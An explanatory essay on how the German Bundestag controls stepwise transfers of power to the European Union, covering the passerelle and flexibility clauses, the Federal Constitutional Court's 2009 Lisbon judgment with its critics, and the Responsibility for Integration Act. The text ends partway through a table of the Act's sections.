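# Parliamentary responsibility for integration as a control on stepwise transfers of power, from the European Union to AI

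## How can the European Union's powers grow without a new treaty?

In German constitutional law, responsibility for integration (*Integrationsverantwortung*) is the duty of the state's organs, above all parliament, to control how the powers Germany has transferred to the European Union develop after the transfer. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 30 June 2009* (2009) set out this duty in a review of the Treaty of Lisbon. The treaty contains clauses that let national governments and the Union's institutions change voting rules, and sometimes widen what the Union may do, without ratification of a new treaty. The judgment required a statute giving parliament its own say over those clauses before Germany could ratify Lisbon.

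### Conferral and ratification

The European Union has only the powers that its member states gave it in two treaties, and the states keep the rest. This is the principle of conferral, set out in Article 5 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* (2020), or TEU. The other treaty, the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), sets out the powers by subject. For instance, only the Union may legislate on the customs union, but it shares the power to legislate on energy and the environment with the states, and it may only support their work in culture and education.

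German lawyers call a body's power to settle the extent of its own powers *Kompetenz-Kompetenz*. The principle of conferral is supposed to deny the Union this power. But Craig (2010), in *The Lisbon Treaty*, reports a predominant concern that the old treaty article on conferral gave the rights of states "scant protection".

The regular way to give the Union more power is the ordinary revision procedure in Article 48 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union*. A member state's government, the European Parliament or the Commission (the Union's executive) proposes an amendment. A convention that includes members of national parliaments normally examines it, and a conference of governments agrees on the text by common accord. Every member state then has to ratify the amendment under its own constitution. In Germany, this requires an act of approval, the statute by which parliament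 consents to a treaty and gives it effect in domestic law. Both the Bundestag, which voters elect, and the Bundesrat, where the governments of the federal states sit, take part.

Governments used this procedure for the large treaties before Lisbon, several of which, such as the Single European Act of 1986 and the Treaty of Nice of 2001, moved more subjects to majority voting. Governments have rarely used it since. Böttner (2020), in *The Commission's initiative on the passerelle clauses*, counts two such amendments after Lisbon: a change to a protocol on transitional provisions and a protocol on the concerns of the Irish people.

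### What Germany loses with the veto

National governments act in the Union through two bodies, the European Council and the Council. The European Council brings together the heads of state or government and sets the general direction. The Council consists of ministers and passes laws, usually jointly with the directly elected European Parliament. The federal government casts Germany's vote in both. So a clause that lets these bodies change the rules also lets the federal government agree to a change the Bundestag has never voted on.

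The Council decides by qualified majority by default. The treaties require unanimity on subjects that governments regard as sensitive, such as tax, foreign policy and social security. This requirement is often part of a "special legislative procedure", in which the Council only has to consult the European Parliament. Under the "ordinary legislative procedure", Parliament and the Council legislate as equals, and the Council votes by qualified majority.

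A tax directive that Germany opposes and the other 26 states support would fail under unanimity. Under qualified majority voting, it would need the support of 55% of the states, or 15 of the 27, representing at least 65% of the Union's population. Germany has about 83.6 million of the Union's roughly 450 million inhabitants, or 18.6%. The other states represent the remaining 81.4%, so the directive would pass easily.

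To stop it, Germany needs allies. Thirteen states can block a measure whatever their size, because only 14 then remain in favour. A smaller group can block if it has more than 35% of the population, but it must include at least four states; otherwise the majority counts as reached. On population figures for the start of 2025, this gives:

| States voting no | Number | Share of population | Result |
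|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1 | 18.6% | Passes |
| Germany, France, Italy | 3 | 46.9% | Passes (fewer than four states) |
| Germany, France, Italy, Malta | 4 | 47.0% | Blocked |
| Germany, Austria, Denmark, Finland, Netherlands, Sweden | 6 | 29.5% | Passes |
| The same six and Poland | 7 | 37.6% | Blocked |

Germany, France and Italy have almost half the Union's people, but they cannot block a measure unless a fourth government joins them, even one as small as Malta's. Under the Ioannina compromise, which Böttner describes, ministers must keep discussing a measure if its opponents reach 55% of what a blocking minority needs. In population terms that is a little over 19%, so Germany alone falls just short and would need a partner such as Ireland to force a delay.

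Defenders of majority voting reply that governments seldom use it against one another. Böttner cites an estimate that ministers settle around 80% of decisions by consensus even where a majority would be enough, and that three or more states have been outvoted only a handful of times. But these figures do not capture the bargaining power that a state loses under majority voting. Ministers who know they would be outvoted have every reason to settle early, and the settlement is then counted as consensus.

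### Simplified revision and the general passerelle

Article 48 TEU also contains two shortcuts. Under paragraph 6, the simplified revision procedure, the European Council may amend Part Three of the TFEU, which makes up nearly half of that treaty and covers the internal market, monetary union, justice and most other internal policies. The European Council must act unanimously and consult the European Parliament and the Commission, plus the European Central Bank on institutional changes in monetary matters. It can skip the convention and the conference, but its decision takes effect only when every member state has approved it under its own constitutional requirements. The decision may not increase the Union's competences.

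Governments have used this procedure once. In March 2011, during the euro crisis, the European Council decided to amend Article 136 TFEU to give the European Stability Mechanism, the rescue fund for euro states, a firm legal footing. The change took effect in 2013. In *Pringle*, a 2012 case about the amendment, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that it could review such a decision, so judges can enforce the ban on new competences.

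Paragraph 7 contains the general passerelle (French for "footbridge"), which changes how the Council decides on subjects without changing the list of subjects. The European Council may move a whole field, or a single case, from unanimity to qualified majority voting, or from a special to the ordinary legislative procedure. The European Council must act unanimously and with the consent of a majority of all members of the European Parliament. The passerelle does not apply to decisions with military or defence implications, and Article 353 TFEU exempts a few further provisions, including the flexibility clause. In July 2022 Council experts listed 67 legal bases that could be switched from unanimity, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council experts scrutinise EU treaty's "passerelle" clause*.

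Under paragraph 7, the European Council must notify national parliaments of its plan, and any one of them can veto it by making its opposition known within six months. If none does, their silence counts as consent and the European Council may go ahead. Under simplified revision in paragraph 6, by contrast, a parliament that does nothing holds up any change that needs its approval.

Strictly speaking, a passerelle transfers no power. The Union can already legislate on indirect taxes, and after the switch to majority voting it can legislate on the same taxes. Böttner emphasizes this, and he is right about the law. But a power that any of 27 governments can block is much weaker than one that 15 of them can use against the wishes of the other 12. The German court called such losses of the veto "drops in influence" (*Einflussknicke*), and the Union's power grows in this practical sense.

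Böttner argues that the European Council could apply the bridging clause to one small part of a field, or even to a single law. The states would have to agree unanimously to the switch, but the Council could then amend that law by majority. He sees such limited use as a way to make a first switch acceptable to reluctant states. It would also let governments give up the veto in steps, each too small to attract much notice in a national parliament.

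### The special passerelles

Besides the general passerelle clause, the treaties contain special ones for individual fields, and their conditions vary a good deal. The European Parliament's study *Passerelle clauses in the EU Treaties* covers six of the special clauses.

| Field | Who makes the switch | European Parliament | National parliaments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign policy (Art. 31(3) TEU) | European Council, unanimously | No role | No role |
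| Multiannual budget (Art. 312(2) TFEU) | European Council, unanimously | No role | No role |
| Family law across borders (Art. 81(3) TFEU) | Council, unanimously | Consulted | Any one can veto within six months |
| Parts of social policy (Art. 153(2) TFEU) | Council, unanimously | Consulted | No role |
| Parts of environmental policy (Art. 192(2) TFEU) | Council, unanimously | Consulted | No role |
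| Enhanced cooperation, in which a group of states goes ahead alone (Art. 333 TFEU) | Participating states in the Council, unanimously | Consulted on a change of legislative procedure | No role |

Only the family-law clause gives national parliaments the veto they have under the general passerelle. The other five leave the decision to governments, so any parliamentary control has to come from national law.

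Böttner points out that the general passerelle also covers the common foreign and security policy, which has a special passerelle of its own. Governments can therefore make the same change of voting rule under Article 48(7), which requires six months' notice to every national parliament and a vote in the European Parliament, or under Article 31(3), which requires neither. Governments in a hurry are unlikely to choose Article 48(7). Similarly, a measure that significantly affects a state's choice of energy sources can move to majority voting through the less demanding environmental clause, provided that its main aim is environmental.

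Governments cannot avoid the parliamentary veto on every sensitive subject. The special clause for social policy excludes social security and the social protection of workers, so in those areas governments would have to use the general passerelle, which is subject to the veto.

### Clauses that widen criminal law

Passerelles change voting rules. Two clauses on criminal law go further and extend the subjects on which the Union may act.

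Article 83(1) of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020) allows the Union to set minimum rules for defining and punishing serious cross-border crimes. It contains a closed list of these crimes, which includes terrorism, human trafficking, corruption and computer crime. The Council may add to the list "on the basis of developments in crime" if it acts unanimously and the European Parliament consents. National parliaments have no part in that decision. Once a crime is on the list, ministers can legislate on it by majority under the ordinary legislative procedure, although a state that believes a draft threatens fundamental aspects of its criminal justice system can suspend the procedure and refer the draft to the European Council.

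The Council used this power in November 2022, nine months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when *Council Decision (EU) 2022/2332 on identifying the violation of Union restrictive measures* (2022) added breaches of EU sanctions to the list. A Council draft described the procedure as exceptional and the war as the exceptional circumstance that justified it. A directive obliging states to punish such breaches followed in 2024. The Union went from having no power in this area to having a law in force in about a year and a half, without needing any ratification.

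The European Public Prosecutor's Office investigates and prosecutes fraud and other crimes against the EU budget. Article 86(4) allows the European Council to extend the office's powers to serious cross-border crime in general. The European Council must act unanimously, obtain the European Parliament's consent and consult the Commission. Its decision amends the text of Article 86 itself but, unlike a simplified treaty revision, does not require approval by the member states under their own constitutions.

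The Commission has proposed using Article 86(4) to extend the remit of the European Public Prosecutor's Office to terrorist offences that affect more than one member state, according to EU Monitor. The proposal seems not to have been adopted, since in November 2026 the Council of the EU's explanatory page *European Public Prosecutor's Office* still described the office's task as dealing with crimes against the EU budget. A new attempt to extend the remit may be under way. In September 2026 the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, proposed that the office should also pursue companies and people who help Russia evade sanctions, according to diplomats who spoke to Politico and are cited in BlackSeaNews' *ЗМІ*. Sanctions evasion is not as such a crime against the EU budget, so this would presumably also need Article 86(4).

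### The flexibility clause

Article 352 TFEU is the oldest and most open-ended of these devices. In EUR-Lex's *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2016), it applies where action proves necessary to attain a treaty objective, within the policies that the treaties define, and "the Treaties have not provided the necessary powers". The Council may then adopt the appropriate measures, acting unanimously on a proposal from the Commission and with the consent of the European Parliament. The Commission must draw national parliaments' attention to the proposal, but they can object only that the states could achieve the aim themselves, and they cannot veto it.

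The clause dates from the 1957 treaty that founded the European Economic Community, where it was Article 235. It came into wide use after October 1972, when the heads of state or government met in Paris and agreed to use it as widely as possible. The Community had no environmental powers at the time, and the 1979 directive on the protection of wild birds rests on Article 235 alone. The regional development fund of 1975 has the same basis. The Single European Act later gave the environment and regional policy their own treaty articles, so the states ratified, a decade or more late, what their governments had already been doing. Because the clause requires unanimity, every government had agreed to each step, but their parliaments had not, at least not by ratifying a treaty.

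In Opinion 2/94, delivered in 1996, the Court of Justice limited how far Article 235 could extend the Community's powers. The Council had asked whether the Community could join the European Convention on Human Rights, and Article 235 was the only possible legal basis. The Court said it could not. Accession would have brought the Community into a separate international system of rights protection, which was a change of constitutional significance, and Article 235 could not be used for measures that in substance amend the treaty without the amendment procedure. The member states later granted the power by amending the treaties, and since Lisbon Article 6 TEU has required the Union to accede.

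The Lisbon Treaty both widened the clause and restricted its use. The old text tied it to the operation of the common market, while the new one extends to nearly all the policies in the treaties, a change the German court took seriously. The European Parliament must now consent to the clause's use, where previously it gave only an opinion. Governments may not use the clause for foreign policy objectives, or to harmonise national laws where another article forbids harmonisation.

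The conference that agreed the treaty added two declarations on Article 352. One, in EUR-Lex's *Declaration on Article 352* (2012), ties the clause to particular objectives in Article 3 TEU and leaves out the broadest objective, promoting peace and the Union's values. The other, in EUR-Lex's *Declaration on Article 352* (2016), repeats from Opinion 2/94 that the clause cannot widen the Union's powers beyond the general framework of the treaties.

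Before the Lisbon Treaty, the clause was the legal basis for hundreds of acts, including the one that created the Community trade mark. The known uses since then look more modest: a 2013 regulation that gave legal force to the electronic edition of the Official Journal, and the "Europe for Citizens" funding programme of 2014.

### Attempts to use the passerelles

By contrast, nobody had used the passerelles since Lisbon took effect in 2009, according to the European Movement's *The "Passerelle" Clauses*, written in early 2023. Andrew Duff, a former member of the European Parliament, called the general clause a "hypothetical adornment" in a 2023 paper for the European Policy Centre (EPC) in Brussels. The obvious reason is that every holder of a veto must agree to abolish it. The Council did use an older passerelle, in the treaty then in force, in December 2004 to give the European Parliament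 co-decision over parts of asylum, immigration and border policy. Governments had largely agreed on that change beforehand.

The Commission made the most systematic attempt between September 2018 and April 2019, with four papers on foreign policy, tax, energy and climate, and social policy. As Böttner describes, on foreign policy it cited a June 2017 case in which objections from a few states prevented the Union from making a statement at the UN Human Rights Council, and two occasions that year when a single state delayed sanctions until the others weakened them. On tax, it estimated that failing to act cost several tens of billions of euros a year. It proposed starting with measures against fraud, which don't affect national taxing rights, and moving to harder subjects later. It also blamed a "unanimity culture" in which governments have little reason to negotiate seriously because they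 can veto whatever they dislike.

The European Parliament's resolution *Implementation of "passerelle" clauses in the EU Treaties* (2023), which passed by 347 votes to 241 with 46 abstentions, called for majority voting by the end of 2023 on human rights sanctions, sanctions against Russia, and fiscal measures on energy. It also called for using the special budget clause for the mid-term revision of the Union's multiannual budget. None of this happened on time. EU leaders agreed the budget revision unanimously in February 2024, after Hungary had held it up for weeks.

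Members also proposed letting a qualified majority activate a passerelle, an idea Parliament had first submitted in June 2022. Duff saw its appeal, since governments would not have to decide which subjects they were giving up. From a national parliament's point of view, this is a defect. In any case, the change needs an ordinary treaty revision, and Duff records that the Council did not pass the proposal on to the European Council, although Article 48 requires it to. In November 2023 the European Parliament's *Bericht zu Vorschlägen des Europäischen Parlaments zur Änderung der Verträge* (2023), a committee report on treaty change, asked for majority voting on direct and indirect taxes, on sanctions and on the intermediate steps of enlargement.

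The recent pressure has been mostly about foreign policy. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called again for majority voting there in September 2025. A year later eleven governments, including those of Germany, France, Spain and the Netherlands, wrote to Kallas, according to Euronews' *11 EU countries demand end to 'obstructive' vetoes on foreign policy* (2026). In the letter, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *11 EU states push to curb foreign policy vetoes*, they say they want to keep seeking consensus but warn that without common action "we will have legitimacy but no strength". They make three cautious requests: more use of abstention, which lets a state stand aside without stopping the others; an end to linking foreign policy to unrelated disputes; and an examination of the treaty provisions that allow a switch to majority voting in selected cases. Hürriyet Daily News judges any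 change unlikely in the short term. Viktor Orbán, whose government had blocked decisions most conspicuously, lost power in Hungary in April 2026, which removes one likely opponent of the switch but also makes it less urgent.

In EUalive's *CFSP*, a September 2026 analysis, Jan Muś argues that the veto is a symptom of deep differences between the member states, which shape their foreign policies and would remain if the veto were abolished. The argument has force for large strategic questions, where an outvoted state can stall, but less for sanctions that 26 governments want and one blocks to win concessions on something else. Böttner adds that states would keep some protection under majority voting in foreign policy, because a government could still invoke vital reasons of national policy and force the question up to the European Council, which decides unanimously.

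The other current debate is about enlargement. The Commission has taken up an idea of Germany, France, Slovenia and the European Parliament for partial majority voting during accession talks, according to DTT-NET's *EU Commission picks up old idea of Germany, France, Slovenia and EP* (2026). Duff, in The New Union Post's *EU enlargement decision-making must change to avoid failure* (2026), wants the Commission to propose a treaty change instead, which would again require ratification in every member state. The eleven foreign ministries are considering a shorter procedure. Hürriyet Daily News identifies the relevant provision as Article 31, whose passerelle gives national parliaments no say.

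## Why did the German court require parliament to approve each step?

On 30 June 2009, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court approved the Treaty of Lisbon but held that parliament must answer to voters for every use of the passerelles and the flexibility clause. Parliament therefore has to vote for each use rather than let it pass without a vote. The treaties would let the federal government use Article 31 to give up Germany's veto in foreign policy without asking the Bundestag, but German law does not allow this because of the court's ruling.

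### The case

The judgment combined two *Organstreit* cases, in which constitutional bodies or their members sue over their rights, and four constitutional complaints, which any citizen can bring. Peter Gauweiler, a conservative member of the Bundestag, brought one of each. The Left party's parliamentary group brought the other *Organstreit* case, and 53 members of the Bundestag joined in one of the complaints. According to Kiiver (2009), in *German Participation in EU Decision-Making after the Lisbon Case*, the challengers' main argument was that the treaty stripped the national parliament of power, made the right to elect it meaningless, and gave that power to a Union with too little democratic legitimacy.

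They challenged the act approving the treaty, an amendment to the Basic Law, and the Strengthening Act, a statute that set out how the Bundestag and Bundesrat would use the rights the treaty gives to national parliaments. The court upheld the first two but found that the Strengthening Act violated the Basic Law because it gave the two chambers too small a part in treaty changes. It barred Germany from completing ratification until a law correcting this was in force.

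All eight judges agreed on the result and seven on the reasons. As Schorkopf notes in *The European Union as An Association of Sovereign States* (2009), no judge wrote a dissent, so the judgment does not show what the eighth judge disagreed with.

### From the right to vote to a ban on open-ended powers

The court began from Article 38 of the Basic Law, the right to elect the Bundestag. *Defending Sovereign Statehood against Transforming the European Union into a State* (Grimm, 2009) explains that the court has always read this article as guaranteeing both the right to cast a ballot and a Bundestag that can make real choices on important subjects. A vote for a powerless parliament would be worth little, so a transfer of powers to the Union can infringe the right of every voter.

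Tomuschat, one of the lawyers who defended the treaty at the hearing, objects to this starting point in *The Ruling of the German Constitutional Court on the Treaty of Lisbon* (2009). He points out that the complainants could not name any specific injury, yet obtained an abstract review of the treaty, which the Basic Law reserved for the federal government, a state government or a third of the Bundestag's members. He concludes that the ruling reads like a political manifesto. Schorkopf answers that the court put the citizen, not the state, at the centre, since the right to take part in legitimising public power belongs to each individual and rests on human dignity. Tomuschat is right that this opens the court to almost anyone. But the federal government had negotiated the treaty, a large majority of the Bundestag had approved it, and 53 members are far fewer than a third. On the stricter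 view, voters would have depended on a state government to sue for them.

The court's next premise, in paragraph 236, is that a decision citizens do not make themselves has democratic legitimacy only if they can hold parliament to account for it. So German institutions may not give the Union a blanket authorisation, a ban the court took from its 1993 judgment on the Treaty of Maastricht. Voters can hardly blame or reward a parliament for something it could not foresee. Paragraph 318 applies this to the passerelles. When parliament ratifies, it must be able to foresee the influence Germany will lose through them, even in individual cases.

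In paragraph 237, the court accepted that an act of approval can only outline a programme, since nobody can foresee everything a large organisation will do. Institutions set up under a treaty form a will of their own, tend to strengthen their own position and interpret their powers in the way that makes those powers most effective. Germany must accept some of this, because the Basic Law calls for the country to take part in European integration.

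The tolerance ends if the powers are vague or if the institutions can extend them on their own. According to paragraph 238, such powers eventually lead to *Kompetenz-Kompetenz*, above all where nobody outside the Union can check how its institutions read the treaties. Under paragraph 239, Germany must refuse a clause that grants such powers or, if the clause can still be read in a way that preserves national control, add safeguards in domestic law. The court put the Lisbon clauses in the second category, so it could approve the treaty and reject only the German statute.

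Halberstam and Möllers (2009), in *The German Constitutional Court says "Ja zu Deutschland!"*, criticize the court's boundary between growth in the Union's powers that must be tolerated and growth that must not. The court compared the Union's implied powers to the American implied powers doctrine but cited only a case from the International Court of Justice. It never mentioned *McCulloch v. Maryland*, the 1819 decision in which the US Supreme Court read the federal government's implied powers very broadly. Under the *McCulloch* standard, far more growth would count as normal. Niedobitek goes further in *The Lisbon Case of 30 June 2009* (2009). The member states themselves agreed to an autonomous legal order and set up a court to give the final interpretation of it, so he argues that it is circular to say they must keep the last word because they are "masters of the treaties".

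As Grimm sets it out from the earlier case law, the defence is that European law applies in Germany only because the German act of approval requires it to, so a measure the act does not cover has no force there. This will satisfy only those who already accept that the act is the source of European law's authority. But the case for a vote on passerelles does not depend on resolving this dispute, because a passerelle changes a treaty rule openly and nobody has to decide whose interpretation of the old rule prevails.

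The warning about *Kompetenz-Kompetenz* also fits the flexibility clause much better than the passerelles. A passerelle cannot add a subject to the Union's list of powers, and in paragraph 322 the court itself found no provision in the treaty that gives the Union power over its own powers. In paragraphs 327 and 328, however, the court was concerned that Lisbon had widened the flexibility clause without requiring any national legislature to agree to its use. Halberstam and Möllers, who accept little else in the judgment, call this perhaps the judgment's most plausible objection.

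Niedobitek argues instead that the new wording narrows the clause. Scholars had long agreed, he writes, that the old reference to the common market did not stop the Community from starting new policies, whereas the clause is now confined to "the policies defined in the Treaties". The 1979 directive on wild birds suggests he is right that the old limit was weak, but it also shows why the judges were worried. Halberstam and Möllers make the better practical point that requiring a German statute for every use makes even modest internal market measures, which the court had previously accepted without one, harder to pass than before Lisbon.

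The last premise, in paragraph 233, is that the transferring act must limit each step of integration and that each step must in principle be revocable. The court found the steps revocable because Lisbon gives every state an express right to leave the Union. But a passerelle can only remove a veto, not restore it. To get a veto back, Germany would need an ordinary treaty revision that every other state ratifies, and alone it can only leave. Because a step is so hard to reverse, the moment of consent matters much more than one would expect from the phrase "in principle revocable".

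### Why the power to object is not enough

The court held in paragraph 319 that national parliaments' power to veto use of the general passerelle is not an adequate substitute for ratification. Moving a subject from unanimity to majority voting changes the treaties, and Article 23(1) of the Basic Law requires a statute for such a change. Without a statute, the Bundestag and Bundesrat would not themselves determine whether the Union is democratic enough for Germany to accept being outvoted on the subject.

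The statute can set a time limit for parliament to act, but paragraph 320 rules out treating silence as approval. The court explains why in paragraph 413. When the two chambers consent, they fix the extent of Germany's obligations and take political responsibility for them before the voters. They remain responsible after ratification for how the treaty develops. A chamber that lets a deadline pass has not taken this responsibility. For the same reason, parliament may not consent in the abstract, before there is a draft decision to judge.

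The default matters in practice because the majority in a parliamentary system normally supports the government. If parliament has only a right to object, the government gets its way when its majority keeps the matter off the agenda. A duty to approve means the government has to introduce a bill, defend it in public and find the votes. The Strengthening Act was weaker than even a right to object, since on some subjects the Bundestag could decide on a veto only if the Bundesrat did not object. The court struck out this restriction in paragraph 415 of its judgment, and Halberstam and Möllers agree with the court on this point.

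Unanimity among governments did not reassure the judges either. According to paragraph 318, ministers may not always realise how far they are giving up their veto for future cases. This argument is weak as it stands, because ministers use majority voting all the time, and Halberstam and Möllers reply that what the procedure entails is "perfectly known". Paragraph 246 offers a stronger argument, that German elections keep their value if the Bundestag retains important powers, or if a government that answers to the Bundestag has decisive influence in Europe. A minister who gives up the veto gives up part of that influence for every later government, and a later Bundestag loses its means of stopping a measure.

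Niedobitek objects that the court had no right to add to the treaty. The treaty specifies the role of national parliaments in the passerelle procedure, and he does not think this is a minimum that states may exceed. He thinks national parliaments have become Union institutions as well as national ones, with rights and duties that Union law defines.

Kiiver's account contradicts Niedobitek's. The treaties determine who casts a state's vote in the Council, and a protocol lets each state decide how its parliament controls the government. Other countries also require ministers to clear their position at home. A minister's vote normally counts even when the minister has ignored parliament, although the German court might treat a treaty change made that way as not binding on Germany. Kiiver's argument seems stronger here, because a government may refuse a passerelle for any reason, including that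 its parliament has not agreed. Niedobitek is more convincing about the purpose of the clause. Its drafters wanted to avoid a fresh round of ratifications, and Kiiver concedes that the judgment removes this flexibility for Germany.

A harder question for the court, from Halberstam and Möllers, is why parliament cannot approve a clause that permits a later move to majority voting, which is a lesser step than the move itself. The member states could have moved every one of these subjects to majority voting in the Lisbon Treaty, and parliament could have approved that in a single vote. The court had admitted in paragraph 317 that the overall loss of influence was "at least generally ascertainable", since majority voting is the Union's normal rule.

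The best explanation is that parliament could see in 2009 which subjects might switch, but not when they would switch, which states would then be members, or whether the Union's democratic legitimacy would by then have kept pace with its powers. In paragraph 317, the court singles out this last point as the one that parliament cannot settle in advance. Schorkopf defends the whole duty on the ground that later involvement compensates for what parliament could not predict when it ratified. He adds that the vaguer and more far-reaching a clause is, the more closely parliament should be involved.

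### What each clause requires

Schorkopf counts 29 variants of amendment and bridging procedures in the treaty. The court sorted the important ones by how much parliament could have known in advance.

| Clause | What German law must require | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified revision | Statute | 312, 412 |
| General passerelle; family-law passerelle | Statute | 319, 414 |
| Special passerelles for foreign policy, the multiannual budget, social policy, the environment and enhanced cooperation | Approval by the Bundestag, and by the Bundesrat where the rules on legislation require it | 320–321, 416 |
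| Flexibility clause | Statute for each use | 328, 417 |
| New crimes on the Union's list; wider remit for the European Public Prosecutor | Statute | 419 |
| Emergency brake | Instruction from the Bundestag, and from the Bundesrat where the rules on legislation require it | 400, 418 |

The court's reasoning is clearest for simplified revision. This procedure covers 172 treaty articles, and the only limit on the content of a change is that it cannot give the EU new competences, so in 2009 nobody could predict how the European Council might use it. The court therefore required the same kind of statute for each change as for an ordinary treaty. Two thirds of each chamber must agree if a change alters the Basic Law's content or makes such an alteration possible.

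Most of the special passerelles need less than a statute because each is confined to a subject that the treaty describes specifically enough. When parliament approved Lisbon, it could see that the environmental clause allowed a later switch to majority voting on certain environmental measures. Only whether and when to use the clause remained open, and a vote in parliament is enough to decide that. The vote is still compulsory because, as the court said in paragraph 320, the government may not give up a veto without the legislature's approval, even where the treaty already names the subject.

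This scale measures predictability, not political weight. Foreign policy is highly sensitive, yet the German requirement for its passerelle is the lighter one. Halberstam and Möllers complain that the court never explained what "sufficiently specific" means. Earlier treaties let the Council change the number of Commissioners by unanimous decision, and the judges did not object. The two critics suspect that the court wanted to assert its power without blocking the treaty, and built its theory around the one thing it could safely strike down. They note that the judges listed five fields as vital to democratic self-government: criminal law, the use of force, taxing and spending, social policy, and culture, including family law and schools. They say the list "maps perfectly" onto the special passerelles, but the match is not exact, since the environment has a passerelle and is missing from the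 list, while schools are on the list without having one.

Their criticism of the emergency brake is more damaging. The court held that the German minister may use the brake, which suspends a draft on criminal justice or social security, only on parliament's instructions. So if parliament is deadlocked or slow, the minister cannot use it, and the draft proceeds under the Union's usual rules. Requiring a vote protects Germany's veto in the case of a passerelle, but it makes the brake, a similar protection, harder to use, which the judges presumably did not intend.

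### Did the court have a basis in the Basic Law?

According to Halberstam and Möllers, the court relied on the wrong paragraph. Article 23(3) deals specifically with the relationship between parliament and government in European affairs. As they read it, parliament may commit the government to a position but does not have to. This rule suits a system in which the majority usually shares the government's aims, and the Strengthening Act was consistent with it. The court passed over the rule and derived a duty to vote from the more general Article 23(1), which it reinforced with Article 79(3), a provision that places certain principles beyond amendment. Halberstam and Möllers say the framers wrote Article 79(3) to prevent another slide into dictatorship like that of 1933, and that the idea that it protects German sovereignty against Europe is an academic invention of the 1980s.

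The critics have a strong case on the history of Article 79(3), but a less clear one on Article 23. Paragraph 3 of Article 23 concerns Germany's part in making European laws, and it requires the government to take parliament's opinion into account. Paragraph 1 concerns transfers of power and requires a statute passed with the Bundesrat's consent. The dispute depends on whether a switch to majority voting is closer to a new European law or to a new transfer. The switch gives the Union no new subject to legislate on, which favours the critics. But it changes a rule that the treaty laid down and parliament approved, and the court can say that only parliament may release the government from that rule.

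Niedobitek also charges that the judges "invented" the term responsibility for integration. Schorkopf traces it to cases about the armed forces, where the court had already faced treaties that develop after ratification. Critics and defenders both cite a 2001 decision on NATO's new strategic concept. Schorkopf finds in it the origin of the idea that parliament stays responsible while a treaty evolves, while Halberstam and Möllers cite it as a case in which the court limited parliament's part in foreign policy. The two readings are compatible, because the court could recognise a continuing responsibility in principle and still find that a particular development needed no new vote. But the precedent gives less support to a compulsory vote than the defenders suggest.

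The German demand for parliament's prior consent appears to be unique among the national rulings on Lisbon that Wendel (2011) compared. Kiiver describes three of the alternatives. The Czech Constitutional Court considered the transfer specific enough and relied on its own power of review. The Dutch Council of State raised no fundamental objection. France's Constitutional Council wanted the constitution amended once, to allow ratification, but not again for each use of a clause. Kiiver thinks it entirely legitimate to treat later steps as covered by the original ratification, and he calls the German approach conservative but not unlawful.

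### Whom the court trusted

The critics ask why the European Parliament's consent, which the general passerelle and the flexibility clause both require, does not count. The court reasoned that voters do not elect that parliament on equal terms, because small states have more seats per person. A German member represents about 870,000 people and a Maltese member fewer than 100,000. The court therefore concluded that the European Parliament can add to the legitimacy that comes from national parliaments but cannot replace it.

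Tomuschat replies that by this standard the US Senate would not be democratic either. Halberstam and Möllers apply the same argument to Germany, whose Bundesrat consists of delegates from state governments and also departs from equal voting, although the court treats it as a chamber of parliament. Schorkopf answers that the demand for equality is universal and that the Union could meet it by changing its electoral rules, but this does not resolve the objection about the US Senate. The court did not need such a sweeping argument, because the European Parliament often gains power from a passerelle, and Kiiver admits that it stands to gain from wider Union powers. A body that benefits from a transfer is a poor choice as the only check on it. German voters also cannot use a European election to punish the Bundestag for giving up a veto.

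Niedobitek sees mistrust of Germany's own institutions throughout the judgment. He thinks the court should have explained what the constitution requires and let parliament and government work out the details. Kiiver thinks the judges distrusted the European Parliament, the Council, the German government, the European Court of Justice and even the Bundestag. If the court had trusted parliament's everyday supervision of ministers, it could have relied on that for these decisions. Halberstam and Möllers add that the Bundestag had deliberately chosen a lighter procedure. They expect the compulsory vote to make parliament publicly responsible for the result without giving it real influence over what governments negotiate.

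In paragraph 413, the judges asked for public responsibility. They wanted a decision for which voters could hold somebody in the Bundestag to account, and a roll call provides that even when the outcome is never in doubt. Kiiver defends the requirement because a formal vote puts the matter on the agenda, obliges ministers to explain themselves and gives the opposition a chance to speak. He expected the Left party, at least, to use that chance. He accepts that a stable majority is unlikely to defeat its own government and that the large parties may approve a measure together with little scrutiny. Where opposition parties control the Bundesrat and its consent is required, they can also block the measure.

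Schorkopf is more hopeful about the members. He thought they took their responsibility more seriously at the hearing, and across party lines. But he concedes that the close tie between a government and its majority can stifle parliament's independence. He adds that even in Denmark, where parliament strictly controls ministers, it is uncertain whether this control changes decisions or makes people readier to accept them.

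## What must the German parliament do before Germany votes yes, and how has that worked?

Germany's representative in Brussels may not vote for a passerelle, or for a measure under the flexibility clause, until parliament has approved that vote. The rule comes from the Responsibility for Integration Act (*Integrationsverantwortungsgesetz*, or IntVG), which parliament passed in September 2009 to meet the court's conditions for ratifying Lisbon. The Act came into force on 25 September, and Germany deposited its ratification in Rome the same day. The earlier Strengthening Act had required no such approval. According to Gröning-von Thüna's *Die neuen Begleitgesetze zum Vertrag von Lissabon aus Sicht des Deutschen Bundestages* (2010), the Bundestag had only asked the government to keep it informed and to try to reach agreement with it before voting. Gröning-von Thüna, who advised the Social Democrats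 in the Bundestag on European policy until August 2010, saw most of the new Act's first year from inside parliament.

### Statute, resolution or instruction

The Act, which the Bundestag has published in English, requires different forms of approval for different clauses. A statute under Article 23(1) of the Basic Law needs a bill, readings in the Bundestag and the consent of the Bundesrat. A resolution is a single decision of the Bundestag, but the Bundesrat must also pass one if the subject involves areas where the federal states have a say.

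| Section | What it covers | What parliament must do | If parliament does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Simplified revision | Pass a statute | The change cannot take effect |
| 3(1)–(2) | The Union's own revenue, accession to the European Convention on Human Rights, new rights for EU citizens, rules for European elections, EU court powers over intellectual property | Pass a statute | The change cannot take effect |
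| 3(3) | A common EU defence | Pass a resolution before the vote and a statute after it | Germany votes no |
| 4 | General and family-law passerelles | Pass a statute before the vote | Germany votes no |
| 5 and 6 | The other special passerelles | Pass a resolution before the vote | Germany votes no |
| 7 | New crimes on the Union's list, a wider remit for the European Public Prosecutor, changes to the European Investment Bank's statute | Pass a statute before the vote | Germany votes no |
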